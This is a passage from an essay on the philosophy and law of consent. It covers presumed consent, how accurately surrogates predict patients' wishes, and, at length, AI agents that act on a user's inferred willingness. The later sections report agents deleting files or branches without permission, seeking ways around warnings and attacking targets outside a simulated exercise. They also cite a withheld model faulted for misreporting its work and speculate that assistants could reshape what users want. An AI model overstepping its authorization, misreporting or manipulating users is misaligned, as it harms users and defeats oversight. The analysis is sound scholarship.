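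Simons sees some force in this contrast but doubts that it makes the transfusion permissible for one patient and impermissible for the other. He is more confident that the law should ignore the contrast when both patients' wishes are clear. If the man who fears needles has signed a form refusing transfusions, a doctor who gives him one should be liable for battery.

Enoch's distinction doesn't help the neighbour much. Few people have deep commitments about their lawnmowers, so the owner's main interest is in having the last say, and a prediction of what she would say doesn't give her that. Enoch reaches a similar conclusion about sex, where each person's final say matters so much that hypothetical consent is no substitute. He allows that there may be exceptions, such as how someone wakes a partner in a long relationship. Defenders of the mental-state view can accept all this as long as they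 add that when hypothetical consent helps justify an act, it does so as something other than consent.

### Presumed consent

Tort law gives predictions of this kind a limited role. A 2017 draft of the third Restatement, which Simons quotes, sets two conditions for what he calls *presumed consent*. The actor must have no reason to believe the other person would have refused, and must be justified in going ahead without actual consent. Courts and scholars have rarely identified this category outside emergencies, according to the abstract of Simons's newer paper on LexBlog.

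Simons's examples mostly involve minor contact. A camper puts a sleeping bag over an acquaintance who has fallen asleep by the fire and begun to shiver. A woman in a cinema taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask her to turn off her phone, and the tap aggravates an old injury. Someone on a first date suddenly takes the other person's hand. None of the people touched had decided to allow the contact, and in his view none of them can recover damages.

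The main limit on acting on a guess is the requirement that doing so be justified. Without it, Simons warns, a doctor could treat patients on the basis of what typical patients want, even when asking would be easy. A contact is easier to justify if it is customary or minor, or if the other person can easily object. Simons quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who describes a narrower class of cases in which the evidence is overwhelming, there is no time to ask, and the act averts a serious loss. A man who shoves a stranger out of the path of a truck meets all three conditions, but the camper doesn't, because he could have woken his companion.

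Sometimes asking first would spoil the surprise. Simons describes a woman who creeps up on a close friend and tickles her. He thinks she isn't liable unless she knew or should have known that her friend would mind, but she should generally stop if her friend tells her to. The operator of a fairground ride has less freedom to guess. If he promises a quiet river trip and then terrifies his passengers, he is liable. Some of them would enjoy the fright more for not expecting it, but many others would hate it, and they can't easily get off.

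It is doubtful whether "consent" is the right word for any of this. Simons quotes the legal scholar Scott Hershovitz, who says that someone who taps another person on the shoulder in the street should believe he doesn't *need* permission, not that he has it. This fits the mental-state view well. If everyone on a street borrows garden tools freely, the custom may mean that the neighbour doesn't need permission to borrow the mower, in which case he has no reason to guess what its owner has decided.

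Opt-out systems of organ donation raise the same question, because they allow surgeons to take organs from a dead person who never registered an objection. Den Hartogh (2011), in *Can consent be presumed?*, argues that whether anyone can presume consent in these cases depends on what consent is. If it is a state of mind, officials may presume it when they have reason to think the dead person favoured donating. Den Hartogh thinks consent is a public act of authorisation, which nobody can presume.

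The mental-act version supports presumed consent less than his contrast suggests. A man who once thought "they can have my kidneys" may have consented, but one who would have said so only if someone had raised the subject has not. A survey showing that most people favour donation can't distinguish the two. Besides, a presumption is only a rule for what officials should do when they don't know whether someone consented, and if they presume wrongly, they take organs from someone who never agreed.

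Silence is better evidence of consent when people know how others will interpret it. Simons borrows an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons in which the chair of a board says it will meet next Thursday unless anyone objects. Nobody does, so the members have agreed. England and Wales have "deemed consent" laws for organ donation, and Parsons and Hayes (2025, *Mental capacity and opt out for organ donation*) explain that these laws exempt groups who are less likely to know about the rule and what it means for them. The exemptions make opt-out donation more like the board meeting, but a citizen who has registered no objection may have forgotten that the law exists, whereas the board members have just heard the chair.

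### When asking is worth the trouble

Suppose the neighbour can telephone the owner. Let *p* be the probability that she is willing, *L* the loss if he takes the mower when she isn't, and *c* the cost of asking, and assume that she will answer reliably. If he takes the mower unasked, his expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If he asks, he pays c and takes the mower only if she says yes. When she is willing he gets to cut his grass either way, so asking is better whenever

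c < (1 − p) × L.

Acting without asking is better only when p is above 1 − c/L. If L is 100 and c is 1, that threshold is 0.99. A neighbour who is 95% sure faces an expected loss of 5 by acting without asking, compared with a loss of 1 from making the call. With c still at 1, the threshold falls to 0.8 if L is 5 and rises to 0.9999 if L is 10,000.

Guerrero reaches a similar conclusion about evidence without the algebra. Jack and Jill each want to know whether a house is empty, Jack because he is counting the town's residents and Jill because she will demolish it if it is. Both question the neighbours, knock and look through the windows, and do so again a week later. That seems enough for Jack but may not be for Jill. Guerrero concludes that when more is at stake, a person needs better evidence, either to be justified in believing something or to act on the belief. He regards affirmative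 consent as a standard of this kind for sex. It specifies what a person needs before he may believe or act as though his partner consents, and does not define consent itself.

The formula depends on what "willing" means. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner has decided to lend the mower, a 69.5% chance that she hasn't thought about it but would agree, and a 0.5% chance that she would refuse. If he counts a loss of 100 only when she would refuse, his expected loss is 0.5, and he needn't call. But on the mental-act version, he also wrongs her if she has decided nothing. If he counts that as a loss of just 2, his expected loss rises to 1.89, and he should call.

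The threshold falls only slightly when some answers are unreliable. If one unwilling owner in five says yes out of politeness, asking prevents 80% of the loss, and the threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.9875.

When he can't ask, he has to compare acting with doing nothing. If acting brings a benefit *B* when she is willing, it is better than doing nothing when p is greater than L/(L + B). If L is still 100, a benefit of 10 requires p to be above about 0.91, while a benefit of 900, such as saving a life, requires only 0.1. This helps explain why doctors may act on much weaker evidence in an emergency. But it also implies that a surgeon should go ahead with a life-saving operation when there is an 85% chance that the patient would refuse, which few people would accept. The calculation treats overriding her authority over her body as just another loss that someone else may weigh against the benefit.

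It also leaves out the neighbour's motive to overestimate p, since he bears the burden of asking while the owner bears most of the loss if he is wrong. Asking also lets her add conditions, such as not using the mower on wet grass. And if she hasn't thought about the matter, his question prompts her to decide, so he may gain a permission that didn't exist before he called. Even someone who thinks consent is purely mental therefore has a reason to ask besides gathering evidence.

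### How accurately people guess

Medicine provides the best evidence about p, because researchers can ask a patient and the relative who would decide for her the same question separately and compare their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation if they became unable to decide, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, as *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than legally assigned next of kin.

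Later work has found much the same. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 papers and found a median agreement of 71% among the studies that reported percentages, with a range from 33% to 100%. The 100% figure came from a study by Volandes with only 14 pairs, in which all the surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description.

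Even these figures can make surrogates seem more accurate than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered what the patient would want after a stroke, and they agreed 76.5% of the time overall. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they agreed 96% of the time. But nearly all the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right slightly more often, in 97.5% of cases. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. It was only 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for a question about joining a certain kind of clinical trial. Of the 100 surrogates who predicted that the patient would join the trial, 57 were right.

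People also think they know more than they do. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used a Swiss survey in which people over 50 and their partners filled in the same questionnaire about the end of life. More than 80% of the 667 respondents felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On average, respondents matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of 11 preferences, such as not dying alone, and got the general direction right on 8.6. They correctly predicted an average of 1.9 of 3 treatment decisions. Still, those who felt sure were more likely to be right.

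People guess wrongly in part because they read their own wishes into others. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps. Among the studies that Clayton and colleagues list, Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs found surrogates more accurate if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail, while Moorman's 2009 study of 2,750 pairs found no gain from informal conversations.

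These surrogates were predicting what someone would choose in an imagined crisis, which is harder than predicting whether a friendly neighbour will lend a mower. They also weren't trying to detect a decision the patient had already made. So the 68% figure is weak evidence of how often neighbours are wrong. But many of the surrogates had been married to the patient for years, and they still fell far short of 99%.

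Guesses about sexual consent are harder to check, because researchers usually have only people's later reports of what they felt. The signals are also often ambiguous. In a 1999 survey by Hickman and Muehlenhard, which Bolinger cites, heterosexual students most often said they had shown consent by not resisting, but a person who is too frightened to move doesn't resist either. Stubbs, in *Sexual Consent and Counterfactual Reasonable Belief*, suggests that to reasonably believe someone consents is to reasonably believe that she would say yes if asked now. This has some appeal as a test of blame, but it concerns what she would say rather than what she has decided.

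Guerrero adds that the other person's state of mind may be indefinite or may change. She may "kind of" endorse an act, have no view about its details, or change her mind during it. Evidence that she was willing an hour ago is then only part of what her partner needs.

### Hearing it from somebody else

Lackey (2021), in *Sexual Consent and Epistemic Agency*, denies that a reliable report from a third person is as good as asking, though it should be if evidence is all that matters. In her example, Sally tells some friends that she consents to sex with Sam that evening, and the friends, who are trustworthy and know her well, tell him. Lackey thinks that Sam may know that Sally consents and still not be permitted to act on it. He needs to hear it from her, however many friends tell him.

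Steglich-Petersen and Munch, in *Proper address and epistemic conditions for acting on sexual consent*, agree that Sam may not go ahead, but they doubt that the kind of evidence he has is the reason. They imagine an expert in body language who can judge whether a yes is sincere better than the person hearing it can. Anyone who cared only about reliability would prefer the expert's word. They also change the case so that Sam arrives early and overhears Sally himself. He now has firsthand evidence, but acting on it still seems wrong.

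Their own explanation is that Sally hasn't consented, because consent is a speech act that a person must address to the one who receives it. They also apply this to a case in which Thomas tells Lisa that Sophia may borrow his lawnmower, but doesn't ask Lisa to pass this on. They hold that Sophia doesn't have his consent even after Lisa tells her, though she has excellent evidence that he would allow it.

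That is hard to believe in the mower case. Most people in Sophia's position would take Lisa's report as permission, and Thomas would probably be puzzled if she apologised. The account also gives an awkward result in a medical case that Steglich-Petersen and Munch discuss. Desirée tells her friends that she consents to a life-saving operation, but loses consciousness before she can tell the surgeon. On their view, the friends speak falsely when they say she consented, although the surgeon may still be justified in operating because he knows what she wants. The mental-state view more naturally implies that the friends are telling the truth.

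The view still has to explain what is wrong with Sam's going ahead. Part of the explanation is that the stakes are high and he could easily ask Sally. But if the friends' reports were reliable enough, p would pass any threshold short of certainty, and many people would still think he should speak to her first. A defender can reply that people who plan to have sex with someone that evening usually mean to do so if things go well between them, which depends on what both of them say and do when they meet. If Sam treats the friends' report as settling the matter, he goes beyond what Sally decided. Thomas's decision about his mower has no such condition, so Sophia can rely on a report of it. This reply doesn't cover unconditional decisions, but such decisions about sex must be rare.

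### Reading a mind to find out

Another way to avoid asking would be to look directly at the owner's state of mind. Renzo's imaginary device, which lights up when someone waives a claim, does this, but real people might object to being connected to it. Nobody needs permission to notice that a neighbour is smiling, but they do need it to read her diary or record her brain activity. If people have a right to keep their thoughts private, finding out whether the owner consents to the borrowing may itself require her consent.

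Some legal systems already protect such a right. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In *Girardi v. Emotiv* (2023), the Chilean Supreme Court ordered a company to delete brain data its headset had collected from a former senator. He had accepted the company's terms of use, but the court held that a customer's agreement doesn't tacitly cover research on his data. A company in that position could hardly defend itself by arguing that the customer was privately happy to contribute.

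Morally, the mental-state view allows secret consent to having one's mind read. Suppose the owner has decided, without telling anyone, that her neighbour may use a brain scanner on her. If he then scans her without asking, he does not violate her rights. This is not circular, because she consented before he switched the machine on.

The circle appears when he tries to justify the scan. He doesn't know beforehand whether she has allowed it, and he can't use the scan to find out without already risking wronging her. A smaller scan that detected only her attitude to scanning wouldn't help, because it would need permission too. To avoid blame, he has to start from evidence he can get without intruding, such as what she says or does in front of him. So even if expression isn't part of consent, someone who wants to read minds blamelessly will usually have to wait until the other person expresses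 consent.

If she never agreed to the scan, he has wronged her by performing it, even if it shows that she had already decided to lend him the mower. He may then take the mower without violating her right to it, but he still owes her an apology for the scan. He has still wronged her if she hears about the scan and decides she doesn't mind, because consent doesn't cover what he has already done.

Permission to look for one thing in someone's mind also doesn't extend to everything else there. The mower's owner may be willing to let a borrower learn whether he can use it, but not what she thinks of his wife. If he asks her, she can choose what to tell him, whereas a scan might reveal both.

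If she has never thought about lending the mower, even a perfect scanner would find no decision. It could show at most how she would probably answer, and he would still have to ask before he had her permission.

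## AI systems that act on inferred willingness

A user asks a software assistant to back up her laptop. The backup needs more space than the disk has left, so the assistant permanently deletes a folder of files she hasn't opened for six years. Based on how she has treated old files before, it has calculated a 95% chance that she won't mind. Her request didn't mention deleting anything, and the assistant didn't ask her first.

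In one version of the case, she had looked through the folder a week earlier and privately decided that the assistant could delete it whenever it needed space. In another, she had never thought about the folder, though she would have said yes if asked. In the last, she had decided to keep it because it held the only copies of some letters.

The table shows whether the deletion violates her rights on each view. The verdicts are inferences from the views, not statements by their defenders. A program may not be able to owe anyone a duty, so the table treats the deletion as an act of the company behind the assistant.

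| | She had decided they could go | She had never thought about it | She had decided to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state view | No | Yes | Yes |
| Standing willingness counts as consent | No | No | Yes |
| Expression views | Yes | Yes | Yes, and more seriously |
| Two routes, with an inner choice as the core | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pluralism | Yes, by running the risk | Yes, by running the risk | Yes, by running the risk and by acting against her wishes |

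The first version is a case of secret consent, and the views disagree about it as they do about the mower. In practice the second version matters more, because people have never thought about most of the files on their computers. On the mental-state view, the deletion violated the user's right even though the assistant correctly predicted that she wouldn't mind, because she hadn't decided anything. A correct prediction amounts to permission only if a disposition to agree is enough for consent, and Simons denies that it is.

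Even the first version depends on exactly what she decided. Many people who think some old files "can go" mean to do the deleting themselves, after a last look. That decision wouldn't cover an assistant that deletes the files without warning.

### What current agents may do without asking

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic worried that people were no longer reading them closely.

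In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files in the user's current project unchecked, because she can review those edits later through version control. Other actions generally go to the checking model, which receives only the user's messages and the commands the agent is about to run. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary because it might persuade the checking model that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

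The checking model's instructions treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk. Anthropic drew this example from a real incident, in which an agent tried to delete branches on a remote server when the user may have meant only the ones on her own machine. By the same rule, a request for a backup doesn't authorise deleting a folder, even if the user has privately decided to allow it.

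The rule that only what the user has said can authorise anything resembles an expression view of consent. Someone who thinks consent is a state of mind can also adopt it as a rule about evidence, because a program that receives only messages has no better evidence of what the user has decided.

In Anthropic's tests, the checking model let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the failures the company examined, the model had identified the danger but overestimated the scope of the user's consent. For example, the user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change but had not mentioned overwriting the project's history.

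OpenAI gives its agents a *confirmation policy*, instructions on when to pause for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
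| Destructive actions in simulated office work, without the policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Looking for a way around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |

The office tests were deliberately full of ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, so their rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The coding figures come from replaying real tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents. They include only behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

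That standard concerns what a typical user would think, not what this user had decided. On the mental-state view, an agent that deletes a folder the user had never thought about acts without her consent, but the standard would probably miss the deletion. The 0.063% figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents act without consent.

OpenAI traces most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and an assumption that whatever the user hasn't clearly forbidden is allowed. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern when it gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often tried to ask for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies.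 An automated reply isn't permission on any view of consent, and it is hardly evidence that someone silently consented. The model may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). She also criticised how the model reported its work to users. This matters for consent too, because a user who doesn't know her files are gone can't object or try to recover them. In November OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a later version.

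### When a click is poor evidence of a choice

These rules assume that what a user says or clicks is good evidence of what she has decided. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of the agent's requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the checking model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

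The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. A person asked about her own letters would probably read the question. Still, the result suggests that users often click "approve" without deciding anything about the command on the screen.

If behaviour is enough for consent, the testers who clicked gave permission. On the mental-state view, someone who clicks without reading hasn't chosen to allow that command, so she hasn't consented to it. On Bolinger's proposal, a clear signal gives permission unless the other person's best evidence undermines it. A company that knows how rarely people read its requests may well have such evidence.

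Inferred consent was a problem in privacy law before it was one for AI systems. Solove (2024) uses Hurd's phrase "moral magic" for the way consent makes collecting personal data lawful, and argues that neither of the two main legal approaches works. In the United States, companies generally post a notice and treat people who keep using the service as having agreed, while European law requires express and voluntary agreement.

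Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, call consent under the present system an illusion. They base their own theory on "subjective intent and understanding", which is close to the mental-state view but also requires the person to understand what she is choosing. They propose a legal standard of *demonstrably informed consent*, under which whoever designs a consent form or screen would have to produce reliable evidence that people understand the important terms they agree to. Companies already do something similar when they make staff answer questions during online ethics training, and Frischmann and Rajtmajer report that their preliminary experiments suggest the method is feasible.

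This proposal shows that the mental-state view can require more asking than its rivals do, although people often suspect that it makes acting without asking too easy. If consent is a state of mind and a click is only evidence of it, a designer cannot rely on clicks that are worthless as evidence. Before deleting the folder, the backup assistant might have to name it, explain that nobody can recover the files, and get an answer that shows the user has understood.

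The standard also requires more than the theory behind it. The user who privately decided to let the folder go has actually consented, if she understood what she was allowing. But the company has no evidence of this, so the law would presumably not recognise her consent. Frischmann and Rajtmajer can defend that result as an acceptable drawback of making companies gather evidence.

A practical objection is that people avoid questions that slow them down. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the agent's requests or told it to stop asking about commands of a certain kind. If every deletion came with a short test, more people would probably do the same. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Perhaps the plans are more often bad, but people may also read them more carefully. A user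 who approves a plan to "delete everything in these two folders" makes one general decision that covers hundreds of files.

### Predicting the answer

A developer who wants an agent to ask for permission less often could also predict the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents a "permission assistant" that does this. It gives a language model a few of the user's earlier decisions about sharing data with AI agents and combines the result with the decisions of similar users. The data came from a study in which people responded to imagined situations. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, which left many decisions unpredicted.

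Even 94.4% is below the 99% that made calling the mower's owner unnecessary in the earlier example, though that threshold depends on the stakes. Accuracy can also be misleading when nearly everyone says yes. A program that approved every request in Claude Code would match users' decisions 97% of the time but let every dangerous command through.

Medicine has a better reason to rely on predictions, because an unconscious patient can't answer. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that most people never write down their wishes, and that those who do often fail to foresee the decision doctors eventually face. Relatives then have to guess, and they are right only about two times in three.

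In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and wishes in imagined medical crises. A statistical model would then use facts such as age, education and religion to estimate what a particular patient would want. They thought it could predict an average person's wishes at least as well as relatives could.

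A newer design, the *personalised* patient preference predictor, or P4, is a language model fine-tuned on one patient's digital traces so that its answers simulate hers. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points to relatives' inaccuracy in predicting what a patient wants, and to the stress of guessing about a life-or-death matter, so the standard for comparison is fairly low. But beating relatives on average wouldn't show that the predictor had learned this patient's own preferences, since a model can do well by learning what most people want.

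Marchegiani (2026) argues against the design in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's messages contain real evidence of what she wanted, doctors and relatives can read those messages themselves, with more context than a simulation preserves. If they contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but that answer will at best reflect what similar people want, not the patient's own values.

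The dilemma may be too simple. A patient may have left thousands of remarks about pain, independence and her grandchildren that together suggest whether she would want a ventilator, even if no single remark settles it. Nobody has time to read them all in an emergency, but a program could find the relevant passages so that the family could judge them without having to trust a simulated answer.

Marchegiani's distinction also matters for consent. A message in which the patient told her sister that she had decided against a ventilator is evidence of an actual decision, and so, on the mental-state view, of a refusal. If she never decided, a program can only simulate what she *would* have decided, and even an accurate simulation supports only hypothetical consent.

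Defenders of these predictors needn't claim more than that. They usually appeal to *substituted judgment*, the rule that a surrogate should decide as the patient would have decided. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, this rule combines a question about what the patient would have chosen with a moral claim that the surrogate should choose the same. A better predictor helps answer the question but doesn't support the moral claim. Enoch's idea of nonalienation does lend that claim some support when the prediction draws on the patient's deepest commitments.

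None of this does much to justify the backup assistant's acting without asking. Doctors predict what a patient would want because the patient can't speak, but the laptop's owner is probably sitting in front of the screen and could answer a question.

### Ten thousand users

Suppose the same assistant makes the same guess about 10,000 people and deletes their files, and 95% of them don't mind. The other 500 do. How many people it has wronged depends on what consent is. Suppose that, of the 9,500 who don't mind, 3,000 had privately decided to allow the deletion and 6,500 had never thought about it. On the mental-state view, there are 7,000 violations, most of them minor. On an expression view, there are 10,000. The number is 500 only if standing willingness is enough for consent.

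Scale may not add anything to the problem. Each user faces a 5% risk whether the assistant has one customer or a million. The total burden of asking rises along with the total loss, so if asking is worthwhile for one user, it is worthwhile for all of them.

But the number of users changes the company's defence. Guerrero's principle excuses a neighbour who takes a mower in the justified belief that its owner has agreed. The company may have an equally good reason to believe that each individual user has agreed, but it can't believe that they all have. It knows in advance that its program will delete the files of about 500 unwilling people, even if it doesn't know which ones. At 99.9% accuracy, the program would still delete the files of about ten.

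The company can find out whose files matter by asking. If it doesn't ask, 500 people lose their files so that 9,500 others can avoid a question. A defender of the company might compare it to an authority that builds a road knowing that some drivers will die on it. People don't usually think the authority wrongs the victims if it has taken reasonable care. The comparison is fair in that nobody can foresee all harm, but the authority, unlike the company, can't find out beforehand who will be harmed.

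The errors may also affect the same people repeatedly. Copies of one program tend to make the same mistake wherever they run, while neighbours who guess about mowers make different ones. A program that has learned that people rarely want six-year-old files will repeatedly misjudge archivists and anyone who keeps a dead relative's letters but can't bear to open them.

The best argument for acting without asking is that people may not answer reliably. The 99% threshold for the mower assumed that the owner would. If users notice only 13.6% of the deletions they would object to, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the same costs give a threshold of about 93%, so the 95% guess would be enough to act on without asking. This argument would be a poor excuse for a company whose constant requests had taught people not to read them.

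### Influencing the willingness that a system detects

An assistant that works with someone every day can change the state of mind it is supposed to predict, while a neighbour who guesses what the mower's owner thinks usually has no effect on what she thinks. The experiment with paid testers suggests one way this can happen. If an assistant asks for approval so often that a user stops reading the requests, and then learns from her clicks that she approves nearly everything, the willingness it detects is partly a result of its own questions.

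The mental-state view deals with this case well, because the program has learned from bad evidence. Someone who thinks behaviour is enough for consent needs another reason to discount the clicks.

The case is harder when the assistant really changes her mind. Suppose it labels the folder as clutter every week and tells her how much faster her laptop would run without it, until she decides the folder can go. She has now made the choice that consent requires. If what the assistant told her was true, this looks like ordinary persuasion, which a friend might also have attempted. If it was false, her consent is probably invalid, like that of a woman who lets an impostor kiss her hand. But if she has merely given up resisting, she hasn't consented at all, just as the owner hasn't when her neighbour takes her mower every Saturday.

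Such influence can happen without anyone intending it. A developer who rewards a program for correct predictions during training also rewards whatever makes people easier to predict, and a user who has stopped caring about her old files is very easy to predict. This is an inference from incentives rather than a known case. A developer could check for the effect by comparing users' attitudes before and after several months of using the assistant.

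Expression views face the same problem, because a program that can make a user willing can probably also get her to say yes. But a question that names the folder at least gives her a chance to notice what she is agreeing to. If the assistant acts on its guess, she may never have to consider whether the willingness it detected was her own. If she stops minding only because the assistant deletes things anyway, Renzo's complaint about the son who takes his parent's money applies to the assistant too.

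### Who is to blame

Defenders of the mental-state view answer many objections by pointing out that someone can be culpable without violating a right. But a program may not understand what it owes to anyone, and perhaps nobody can sensibly blame it. If so, the mental-state view implies that there was neither a violated right nor a culpable actor in the first version of the case, where the user had secretly decided that the files could be deleted. An expression view still implies that a right was violated, which looks like an advantage.

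A natural reply is that the people who built the assistant are to blame. Developers who let a program delete files based on a guess that the user is willing can easily infer that it will delete some files people want to keep, so they are culpable in Hurd's and Ferzan's sense. They are equally careless towards every user, including the one who happened to have consented. Keiser would add that they wronged even her if they exposed her to an unjustified risk.

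This reply works well when developers were careless, but less well when they were careful. A company may test its product thoroughly and still ship one that makes a rare, unforeseeable mistake. If the mistake destroys files the user had decided to keep, defenders of the mental-state view can still say that the deletion violated her right, and the company may owe her compensation even though nobody is to blame. If she had secretly agreed to the deletion, she has nothing to complain about except perhaps the lack of an explanation.

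Another possibility is to blame the user, who chose to run the assistant. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that others depend on. That advice makes the most sense when the files belong to someone else. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to cancel her job on a shared computer system. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been a colleague's. She had no power to consent for the colleague, and she may deserve some blame if she let the agent run unsupervised. But it seems harsh to blame a user for approving her sixtieth request of the day when so few of the testers noticed a dangerous one. And when a user loses her own files, blaming her means that nobody owes her anything.

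However, restraint doesn't always depend on blame. A neighbour may hold back because he fears reproach, but a program holds back if its developers designed it to. OpenAI cancelled the release without first having to settle whether GPT-6.1 Astra was blameworthy. Developers who accept the mental-state view can build in a rule against acting without good evidence of consent, and those who accept an expression view can build in nearly the same rule.

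The backup assistant could also avoid most of the problem by moving the folder to cheap storage elsewhere and telling the user where it is. Even this goes slightly beyond her request, and if the files are confidential, she may object to having them copied at all. But if she wanted to keep the files, she still has them, and if she had never thought about them, she can now decide whether to keep them.
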